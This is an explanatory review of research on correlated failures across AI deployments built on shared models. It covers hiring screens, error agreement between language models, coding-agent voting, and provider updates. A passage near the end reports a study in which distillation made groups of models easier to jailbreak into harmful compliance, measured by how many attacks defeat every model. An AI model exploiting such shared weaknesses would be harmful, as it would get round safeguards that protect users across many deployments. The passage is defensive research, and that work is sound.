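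### Unreported failures and faulty repairs

The strength of pooled evidence depends on how many failures are reported. In the clinic example, suppose the staff notice one missing allergy in five, and report one in five of those they notice. The five omissions a month then produce one report every five months, instead of five a month. If the provider needs three similar reports to suspect a common cause, it will wait 15 months on average, and by then about 75 patients will have notes that omit their allergy. This is still far faster than a single clinic, which at the same rates would make its first report after about 200 years.

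Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report. A nurse who corrects a line in an AI-written note has much less reason to tell anyone. If she does complain, it will probably be to the company that sold the clinic its software. That company may fix the problem by adding an instruction to the model without telling the model's provider, so the provider's other customers never learn of it.

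The other difficulty is that one repair can spread a new error to every deployment. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Suppose a flaw makes 10 of 1,000 deployments fail each month, and the proposed repair has a 2 percent chance of breaking all 1,000. The repair would cause 20 failures on average, so it's worth making if the flaw would otherwise last more than two months. This assumes that 1,000 failures on one day are no worse than 1,000 spread over eight years. Anyone who thinks the single day is worse, as Wildavsky would have, should want more evidence that a repair works before it goes to everyone. The PHP team waited about two years, and the flaw remained in place throughout.

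## Whether a flaw in one model reaches every deployment built on it

Companies add their own instructions, documents, fine-tuning and checks to a shared model, so a flaw in the model may cause failures in one deployment but not in another. If so, this weakens both the pessimists' argument that a flaw will strike many deployments at once and the optimists' argument that the provider can find it by comparing similar complaints, because both assume that the flaw turns up in most products built on the model. Much of the evidence comes from hiring, where one person applies to many employers and researchers can see whether the same people are rejected everywhere.

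### A measure of shared failure

*Picking on the Same Person* calls this pattern *outcome homogenization*. Its measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. The expected share is the product of the systems' separate failure rates.

Suppose three employers screen the same 1,000 good applicants and each wrongly rejects 200. If their mistakes are independent, we would expect all three to reject 8 applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent). If all three reject 40, that is 5 times the number expected from independent mistakes. If the employers use one identical screen, they all reject the same 200 people, which is 25 times the expected number. Each employer has a 20 percent error rate in every case, so none of them could detect the difference from its own records.

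The measure has no fixed upper limit. Three identical systems score 25 if each fails 20 percent of people, but only 4 if each fails half, so values from different settings aren't directly comparable. For two systems with the same failure rate *p* and correlation *r*, the measure equals 1 + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. A correlation of 0.1 and a failure rate of 1 percent, as in the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, give 10.9. A high value also doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since some people should be rejected everywhere, such as applicants for lawyers' jobs who haven't passed the bar exam.

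### Sharing data and sharing a model

*Picking on the Same Person* describes a set of experiments that used German credit records and American census records to train models for related predictions, such as whether a person has a job and whether the same person has health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate random sample of the same size. Over 25 runs of each comparison, the models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often, although the error rates were almost the same. The difference shrank as the samples grew. It was also much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

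Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on shared failures. For images, the researchers trained one model to detect earrings in celebrity photographs and another to detect necklaces. They built such pairs in three ways: by training from scratch, by fine-tuning the image foundation model CLIP, and by "probing," which leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output. The models trained from scratch shared the most failures, followed by probing and then fine-tuning. The researchers had expected probing to produce the most and training from scratch the fewest. They suspect that models trained only on the celebrity photographs picked up quirks of that collection, which CLIP's much broader training helped to avoid.

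They also adapted RoBERTa, a language model, to four collections of text, including film reviews and news articles. As before, probing homogenized outcomes more than fine-tuning did. Another method reduced homogenization about as much as full fine-tuning while adjusting only 0.08 percent as many weights, so the number of weights that two deployments share is a poor predictor of how alike they will be.

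These results are encouraging for companies that fine-tune, but the foundation models date from 2019 and 2021 and the tasks were narrow. Many companies that use a modern language model don't change its weights and only write instructions for it.

### When separate companies' systems fail together

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) studied commercial services, using tests from 2020 to 2022 of nine systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, three for each of three tasks. On all eleven collections of test cases, the three systems for a task were all wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Results for three of the collections show how much the ratio of observed to expected joint failures varies.

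| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three actually wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| Recognizing emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 |
| Judging whether a text is positive (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

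Improvements to one system mostly helped people whom another system already served well. Cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27 percent of the errors a system could have corrected, but only 10 percent of the errors it corrected. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service corrected 303 errors on the WAIMAI dataset, and at least one of its two competitors had already been right on each of them.

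These systems are now old, and they came from different companies, so a shared model probably did not make them fail together. Some cases may simply be hard. Toups and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for difficulty, because a case that is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. They had no trouble labeling the faces that all three systems got wrong.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much depends on that choice. The study covered the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 451 models to a harder set. After adjusting for the difficulty of each question, the researchers found that most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, a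 question that all of them got wrong counted as hard, and the models seemed unrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

When every system fails the same person, the reason makes little difference to them, but it matters a great deal in choosing a remedy. Switching to another model helps only if the fault lies in the model rather than in the person's case.

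### One vendor behind 156 employers

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted through pymetrics to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in a role played from how random people played. Employers usually rejected applicants the model didn't recommend. The system had a common core and a layer for each customer, much like deployments of a shared language model, though it didn't use one.

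The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If decisions were independent at that rate, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10 percent were. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected from all ten, compared with an expected 1 in 6,000 or so. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so that 4 percent is about 21 people. But Bommasani and colleagues also compared the data with each position's own rejection rate, and at every number of applications they found more people rejected from every position than independence would predict.

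Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one company, but few people applied to two companies that used the same one. Most of the excess therefore came from models that pymetrics had customized. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so each model received the same record of an applicant's play, and the models tended to weigh it in similar ways.

The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. Of the fictitious people with two applications, 58.2 percent got no response from either company, against a predicted 57.7 percent. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess of such rejections in the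 pymetrics data may be distinctive of screening by a single vendor. However, the economists had designed their résumés to be about equally attractive. Real applicants differ, and a weak one may be rejected by many companies even if they decide independently. The pymetrics data contain no independent measure of ability, so some of the repeated rejections may have been correct.

Customization kept one kind of flaw from reaching every employer. Across all applications combined, the selection rates of the main racial groups passed the usual American test for discrimination, which requires each group's rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Among individual positions with enough data, 10.6 percent failed the test for Black applicants. The positions that failed received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

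To see whether any applicants were rejected by every model, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions linked to their actual applications through other applicants. They needed 25 applications to have a 99.9 percent chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

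### Who gains from a shared screen

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models the whole market, because an employer who rejects one applicant usually hires another. It extends *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which studied two firms. In the model, all firms want the most able applicants but see only imperfect estimates of ability. The firms either share one estimate of each applicant (monoculture) or each make their own (polyculture).

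The number of people hired is the same whether firms share one estimate of each applicant or use separate ones. Under monoculture, an applicant whose single estimate is high enough gets offers from every firm and chooses the one they like best. With separate estimates, applicants tend to get offers from whichever firms happened to overrate them, and those may not be firms they like. So applicants on average end up with employers they prefer under monoculture.

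When firms share one estimate of each applicant, an unlucky estimate can leave a very able person with no job at all, whereas at least one firm would almost certainly recognize that person if many firms made separate estimates. Firms also lose, because they hire a weaker applicant instead. Monoculture does reduce the advantage of people who can afford to send many applications, because extra applications no longer give them extra chances at a favorable estimate. Peng and Garg note that their results don't address the danger of a shared bias against a racial or social group.

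*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that people excluded by a shared system have a strong fairness complaint only if some affordable alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it onto others. This is a good argument where people compete for a fixed number of jobs. It doesn't apply to failures outside such competition, such as a model leaving an allergy out of a patient's notes, because no other patient benefits from the omission.

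### Instructions, randomness and further training

Companies that don't alter a model's weights can still give it different instructions. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the instructions. Even a single model's predictions varied somewhat when the wording changed. The models resembled one another, but few people got a bad result from every model.

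Wording doesn't seem to be the main cause of shared errors. Kohli found that nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones, and the equivalent number stayed at about two when Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers or increased the randomness. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. But Kohli gave all nine models the same change each time, so the test doesn't show what would happen if each had its own instructions.

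Most language models also choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) examined repeated attempts by one model, gpt-oss-120b, at problems from a mathematics competition for AI. At a temperature of 1, the errors in separate attempts at a problem were almost uncorrelated, and the wrong answers were spread over many values. Varying the instructions as well only lowered the score.

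That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because each attempt at a problem has the same chance of going wrong. Suppose every deployment meets the same situations, and a flaw matters in a fraction *f* of them. In those situations each deployment fails with probability *s*, independently of the rest, and nothing else ever causes a failure. Two deployments then both fail in a fraction *f s*² of situations, and the correlation between their failures is

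*s*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *f s*)

For a rare flaw, the correlation between failures in different deployments is very nearly *s*, the probability that the model goes wrong when the situation arises. If the model goes wrong half the time, the correlation is about 0.5, and if it goes wrong every time, the correlation is 1 at any temperature. Randomness therefore makes intermittent mistakes less correlated across deployments but has no effect on mistakes the model makes reliably.

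Further training can make models' decisions more alike or less alike. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models from ten developers before and after post-training. The study gave each model job advertisements in 76 occupations, each with two applicants, and asked whom to call for an interview. It changed names and graduation dates to make the same applicant appear to be of a different race, sex or age. Post-training made the models' decisions much more alike, and the share of applicants excluded by all of them rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent.

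Some of this was an improvement, because the models got better at picking the applicant whose skills and degree fitted the job. But post-training also made them 3.6 percent less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. The researchers could trace the change in the Olmo models, whose developer publishes versions from each stage of training. The bias against older applicants grew in the same stage that most improved the choice of candidates. Companies that fine-tune a shared model might likewise make their copies more alike if they all train toward the same goal on similar examples.

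### Training models that fail separately

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer could train several accurate models from one dataset that rarely all fail the same person. The answer depends on why a model fails. Some errors come from random choices in training, such as the starting values of the weights, so a model retrained with new random choices may not repeat them.

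Cohen and colleagues prove that training with new random choices gives models whose errors are close to independent, provided the training method is replicable. A replicable method usually produces exactly the same model from different samples of data if the random choices stay fixed, so the model must depend mostly on those choices. If one model alone is unlikely to fail a given person, the chance that all the models fail that person falls exponentially with the number of models.

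Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining on the same data can't fix them. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 belongs to a group that is qualified in an unusual way. A sample of 10,000 records has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from the group, and every model trained on that sample may then reject its members. With 30,000 records the chance falls to 5 percent, and with 70,000 to 0.1 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method needs an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*γ*, where *γ* is the acceptable chance that all the models fail together.

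Their theorems concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, not language models. To use the idea, a provider would also have to train and run several versions of its model, losing some of the savings from sharing one model.

### Which layers reduce correlation

The formula for randomness also applies to checks. If the model always fails in some situation, and each deployment has its own independent filter or reviewer that lets through a fraction *s* of the bad outputs, the correlation is again about *s*. Among 1,000 deployments, checks that catch half of the bad outputs leave about 500 failing together, and checks that catch 99 percent leave about 10. But if every deployment uses the same filter, or asks the same model to review its own work, the checks tend to miss the same outputs, and the failures stay almost as correlated as they would be without checks.

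| Layer | Shared flaws it can reduce | Shared flaws it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own instructions | Errors that depend on wording | Errors the model makes under any wording |
| Randomness in the model's output | Intermittent errors | Errors the model makes every time |
| Fine-tuning on the company's own material | Errors in the tasks that the material covers | Gaps that the material doesn't fill, and biases common to everyone's material |
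| Documents and tools | Missing or outdated facts | Misreading of the documents themselves |
| Checks that don't use the same model | Whatever they catch | Plausible errors that reviewers accept |

None of these layers helps during an outage. A company then needs a fallback outside the provider's control, such as staff who can do the work or a model from another developer. A second model can also check the first one's answers, as long as the two don't make the same mistakes.

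## Whether models from different developers fail independently

Kohli's nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones would, which is a reason to doubt that models from different developers fail on different cases. Engineers debated the same question decades ago about programs written by different people.

In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about 3 inputs in a million.

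### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, working without communicating, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases, and the researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. Later work traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI.

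Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why this should happen, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their account to AI systems that check each other. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) be the probabilities that two programs fail on input *x*. Even if nothing connects the programs, the chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is

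mean of *a* × mean of *b* + covariance of *a* and *b*

The covariance is positive whenever the same inputs tend to be hard for both programs. For example, if each program fails half the time on the hardest 2 percent of inputs and never on the rest, the two fail together 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The covariance can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if teams use different methods that make different inputs hard, their programs could fail together less often than independent ones.

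Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five coding agents, which are tools that let a language model write, run and revise code. They used 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 trial cases, and 27 of those 48 made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

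The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Programs written by different agents and in different languages made this mistake. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

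Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three. But one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and a vote easily corrects for one bad member. Voting was less effective against the shared mistake. About 68 percent of the possible groups of three had no failures, but the others averaged about 416 each, presumably because two of their three members had made the same mistake about the circle.

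### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models with a simpler measure, error agreement, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the models' recorded answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one from Stanford's HELM project and one from the company Hugging Face. Two models choosing at random among the wrong options would match a third of the time on HELM questions, which have three wrong options, and a ninth of the time on most Hugging Face questions, which have nine.

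| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Error agreement expected by chance | Average error agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM.

Error agreement matters most to someone who compares two models' answers and investigates when they differ. If both models are wrong in different ways, the comparison still reveals a problem. At the chance level on HELM, this would happen on two-thirds of the questions both models get wrong, and at the level Kim and colleagues found, it happens on 40 percent. Error agreement doesn't measure how often both models are wrong on the same question. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, only that frequency matters, because two wrong answers are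 always the same.

Kim and colleagues also looked for what makes two models agree. On HELM, having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points to error agreement. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer on about 74 percent of the questions they both missed, even if they came from different companies. On Hugging Face, accuracy added about 5 points, a common developer 7 and a common architecture 8. Buying from two companies therefore avoids some agreement, but customers usually want accurate models, whose errors agree the most.

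Some pairs of models from different developers made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the HELM questions, and on 99.87 percent of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A customer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

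Agreement between models also matters when many organizations judge the same thing, such as trading firms reacting to the same news or employers reading the same résumés. Kim and colleagues simulated the hiring case with 20 language models and real résumés. Each firm ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 percent of them (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a model chosen at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview.

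If all the firms used one model, they would all interview the same people, and 75 percent of applicants would get no interviews, rather than 20 percent. Twenty firms with assorted models shut out about as many people as five or six firms that decide independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so the 20 percent figure overstates the harm from shared mistakes.

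In a further simulation, each firm had one job to fill. The firms made their best hires when they used each developer's latest model. Those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy made up for the lost variety. The firms made their worst hires when they all used one randomly chosen model. Applicants got jobs they liked better on average when the firms shared a model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts.

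### Correcting for chance and for tempting answers

Simple agreement can be misleading because two very accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of similarity called CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right on 81 percent of questions and both give the same wrong answer on another 0.3 percent, so the expected agreement is 81.3 percent. If they agree on 87 percent, the score is the 5.7 points above expected agreement divided by the 18.7 points between expected and complete agreement,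 or about 0.30. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version of the score uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it distinguishes a model that barely prefers an answer from one that is nearly certain of it.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models that anyone can download. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits Bone and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models' decisions more alike. Models with an unusual architecture didn't reliably make different mistakes.

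Similarity also affects how well one model can check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without a list of correct answers. One judge, the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, marked 71 percent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model as correct, and 67 percent of those from a large Llama model made by Meta. But the small Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 41 percent right compared with the Llama model's 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other companies, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same bias and explained that a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

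The options in a multiple-choice question are also not equally attractive. If a question invites a common misconception, almost every model that gets it wrong will choose the same option, so even unrelated models will seem alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this effect on each question. They tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks, and each model answered every question five times.

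For each pair, they took the cases in which at least one of the two answers was wrong, and counted the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. They then worked out what that share would be if nothing connected the two models. If *p* and *q* are the models' error rates, it is

*p q* / (*p* + *q* − *p q*) × *h*

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. Tieman and Markou estimated the correction for tempting answers, *h*, by calculating how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models matched on each question, then averaging over the questions. If two models each make errors 30 percent of the time, independently of each other, the fraction is 0.09 divided by 0.51, or about 0.18. If the other models' wrong answers match 40 percent of the time, the expected share is 0.18 × 0.40, or about 0.07. A pair that gave the same wrong answer in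 20 percent of cases would then have an excess of (0.20 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.07), or about 0.14.

They also needed a way to tell which models are alike without looking at the test answers, so they used a file-compression program. Each model wrote 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests. If two replies follow similar patterns, a compressor can use what it learned from one to shorten the other, so the two together take up less space. The researchers then scrambled the characters in every reply and compressed the replies again to measure how much of this similarity came only from how often each character appeared, and they removed that part.

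The excess agreement on wrong answers fell by about half, from 0.167 among the most alike pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Differences in the meaning of the replies, which are what a customer comparing two models would notice, barely predicted the excess. It was 0.141 among pairs whose replies were most similar in meaning and 0.139 among pairs whose replies were least similar.

The link between the compression measure and shared failure pointed the same way on all ten benchmarks, but it was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. It also depends on the scrambling step, since without it the more different pairs had slightly more failures in common. The correction for tempting answers can either understate or overstate shared failure. It uses the other models as its reference, so it treats a mistake that all 38 models make as a feature of the question, and those mistakes would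 do the most harm in an economy with several providers. It also assumes that two models' errors are spread at random across questions, so if some questions are harder than others, it counts the extra joint errors as excess. Jo, Garg and Raghavan found that adjusting for difficulty can remove most of the apparent agreement between models.

### Faulty questions

Some shared "errors" are correct answers to badly made questions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions that Goel and colleagues also used. On 160 of the questions, no model gave the answer in the key. All 37 models gave the same answer to one of these questions, and 36 agreed on the answer to each of six others. In six of these seven cases, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

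A small number of faulty questions can make accurate models look more alike than weak ones. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions with ten options each, and the answer key is wrong for 300 of them. Suppose also that every model gives the truly correct answer to those 300, and that the models are otherwise independent.

| Error rate on the sound questions | Sound questions both models get wrong | Same wrong answer on those | Error agreement, counting the 300 faulty questions |
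|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1,552 | 172 | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 97 | 11 | 78 percent |

The models in this example share no flaw, but their error agreement triples as they improve. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found the same trend, so part of what they found could come from the tests rather than from shared flaws.

Faulty questions can't easily explain the overall level of agreement, though. To raise error agreement from 0.13 to 0.42 on their own, they would have to make up about a third of the questions that a typical pair of models both got wrong. Half of Bradley's pairs had more than 4,500 such questions, so well over 1,000 would need to be faulty. Bradley considers faulty questions exceptional. On the rest of the 160, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer varied widely, from about a quarter to nearly all.

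Kim and colleagues also tested models without an answer key, by comparing their ratings of résumés with a person's ratings. The models' errors were strongly correlated, and more so among the accurate models. But this test has a similar weakness, because if the person misjudged a résumé, every model that rated it sensibly would appear to make the same error. Ron and colleagues came across another version of the problem, in which some of the programs that failed had used a mathematically correct method to measure an angle but got a different result from the reference program when the numbers were very close.

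Multiple-choice tests also differ from most of the work organizations give to models. A model can go wrong in many ways when it summarizes a contract, so two models are less likely to make the same error than on a question with only three wrong options. However, test questions are separate and clearly worded, while real documents can contain an ambiguity that misleads every model that reads them. Both studies used multiple choice partly because nobody has a reliable way to grade free text on a large scale.

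### Programs that vote

Code avoids some of these problems because models write it freely and a computer can check it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction. They checked each program on 10 ordinary tests and about 20 tests of extreme cases, such as the largest allowed input. The correct outputs came from human-written programs.

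For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. In about two-thirds of pairs, the overlap was significantly greater than chance. The overlap was even greater on the extreme cases, where a backup would be most useful.

They then simulated majority votes and compared the improvement with what independent failures would have allowed.

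| Group of five programs | Share of the possible improvement that voting achieved |
|---|---|
| All from one model | 24 percent |
| From at least two models | 44 percent |
| All in one programming language | 37 percent |
| All with one style of instruction | 42 percent |

Voting worked best with a mixture of models, but it still gave less than half the benefit it would have given if failures were independent. Votes of five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, while independent failures would have allowed roughly 0.95. Going from three programs to five hardly changed the share of the possible benefit that voting achieved. Even the best pair of models, at 0.97, did no better than OpenAI's GPT-OSS alone, at 0.98. A buyer choosing among these twelve models would have done better to find the most reliable one and use only that.

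The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. For one problem about positions on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had made the same mistake of looking at overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignoring where things were on it. These programs happened to fail on different tests, but a new kind of input could make them all fail together.

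In one respect the results contradict the multiple-choice studies. The stronger models in this group had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, which tended to make the same elementary mistakes. For example, 254 programs for one problem were too slow because they used a needlessly long calculation, and 209 of them came from four models. The strongest models never made that mistake. Two programs from the same strong model still tended to fail the same tests. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the disagreement between the studies, and so may the choice of problems, since Nogueira and colleagues left out those that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. They also tested none of the leading developers' largest models, so the question remains open for the models large organizations would most want to use.

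### Shared weaknesses to attack

Attackers look for mistakes that a model can be pushed into, and these mistakes may be much rarer in ordinary use. Security researchers usually report how often attacks succeed against one model, or whether an attack on one model also works on another. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure for a whole group of models, called systemic adversarial robustness. This is the smallest number of attacks that together defeat a chosen share of the group, divided by the number of models in the group. If the chosen share is all of a ten-model group, the score is 0.1 when one attack defeats every model and 1 when each model needs its own attack.

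Finding the true minimum is impractical, so the researchers estimate it by looking for an attack that defeats as many models as possible, setting those models aside, and repeating the search on the rest. The estimate can be too high, because the search may miss a better attack, but it can't be too low.

In a simple trial with programs that recognize handwritten digits, groups that differed in design and training scored higher than groups that differed only in their random starting values. The researchers then asked whether distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, would make a varied group of language models easier to defeat. Distillation is common because it is an inexpensive way to pass on a strong model's abilities. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

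Researchers tested two groups of models, one with eight models from five developers and the other with six models, five of them Qwen. They trained all the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they counted the attacks needed to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request.

| Group | Average attacks needed before distillation | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs |
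|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Six models, mostly Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

The likely reason is that a student model learns to respond as its teacher does, including where the teacher goes wrong. When models with different weaknesses learn from the same teacher, their weaknesses start to overlap, and one attack can work on several of them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the training text, so screening that text may not prevent this.

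Distillation may also simply make each model easier to attack. The researchers checked this with ten small language models. Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced the models' individual resistance by 5.3 percent, while the number of attacks needed to defeat 85 percent of the group fell by 15 percent. A developer that tested only its own model would have seen a minor change and missed most of the effect on the group. The attacker in these experiments had full access to the models, which outsiders don't have when a provider runs a model on its own computers, so the numbers probably understate the effort a real attacker would need.

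Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also makes it hard to judge independence from a list of providers. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to avoid comparing a model with others derived from it. But two companies can both train their models on the outputs of a third company's model, and customers would normally have no way to find out.

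### Checking a pair of models directly

Using two providers protects a customer against faults that begin at one of them, such as an outage or a bad update. It does less against mistakes that both models learned from similar training. Ghanem argues that "a different vendor" is too crude a test of independence, because rival developers usually train on much of the same public text even if they differ in everything else. Ghanem reports no experiments but offers a test that an organization could run on its own work.

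In the test, the organization compares how often the checking model misses the original model's errors with how often it misses errors that staff or some other source planted in similar work. If the checker misses 30 percent of the original model's errors and 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the two models share blind spots. A ratio of 1 means that the checker is no worse at finding the original model's errors than the planted ones. Ghanem recommends calculating separate ratios for different kinds of error and repeating the test whenever either model changes.

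The results can vary widely between pairs of models. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, votes among five programs from GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69 percent of the improvement possible if the programs failed independently, compared with 44 percent for mixed groups in general. Votes that combined two weak models were less reliable than the programs that went into them.

An organization can also use checks that don't rely on a language model. Ghanem points to programs that follow fixed rules and to mathematical proofs that code meets its specification. These don't share a model's habits, but they catch only the kinds of error they were designed to catch. In the clinic example, a simple program could compare the allergies listed in a patient's record with those in the finished note. It would find a missing allergy whichever developer's model wrote the note, unless the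 patient first mentioned that allergy during the consultation.

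## Provider updates that changed a model's behavior for all its users

Customers can follow Ghanem's advice to repeat the test whenever either model changes only if they know that a model has changed, and often they don't. A provider can change how its model behaves while customers' software keeps sending requests to the same address under the same model name.

### What a provider can change

The most far-reaching changes are to the model's weights. The provider may train the model further, perhaps to make it resist a new kind of attack, or replace it with a compressed copy that costs less to run.

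In its own products, the provider also writes the model's standing instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions affected users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Default settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers, also affect its behavior. So does the serving software, which runs the model on the provider's chips and picks each word from the probabilities the model calculates. Routing software decides which group of servers handles a request.

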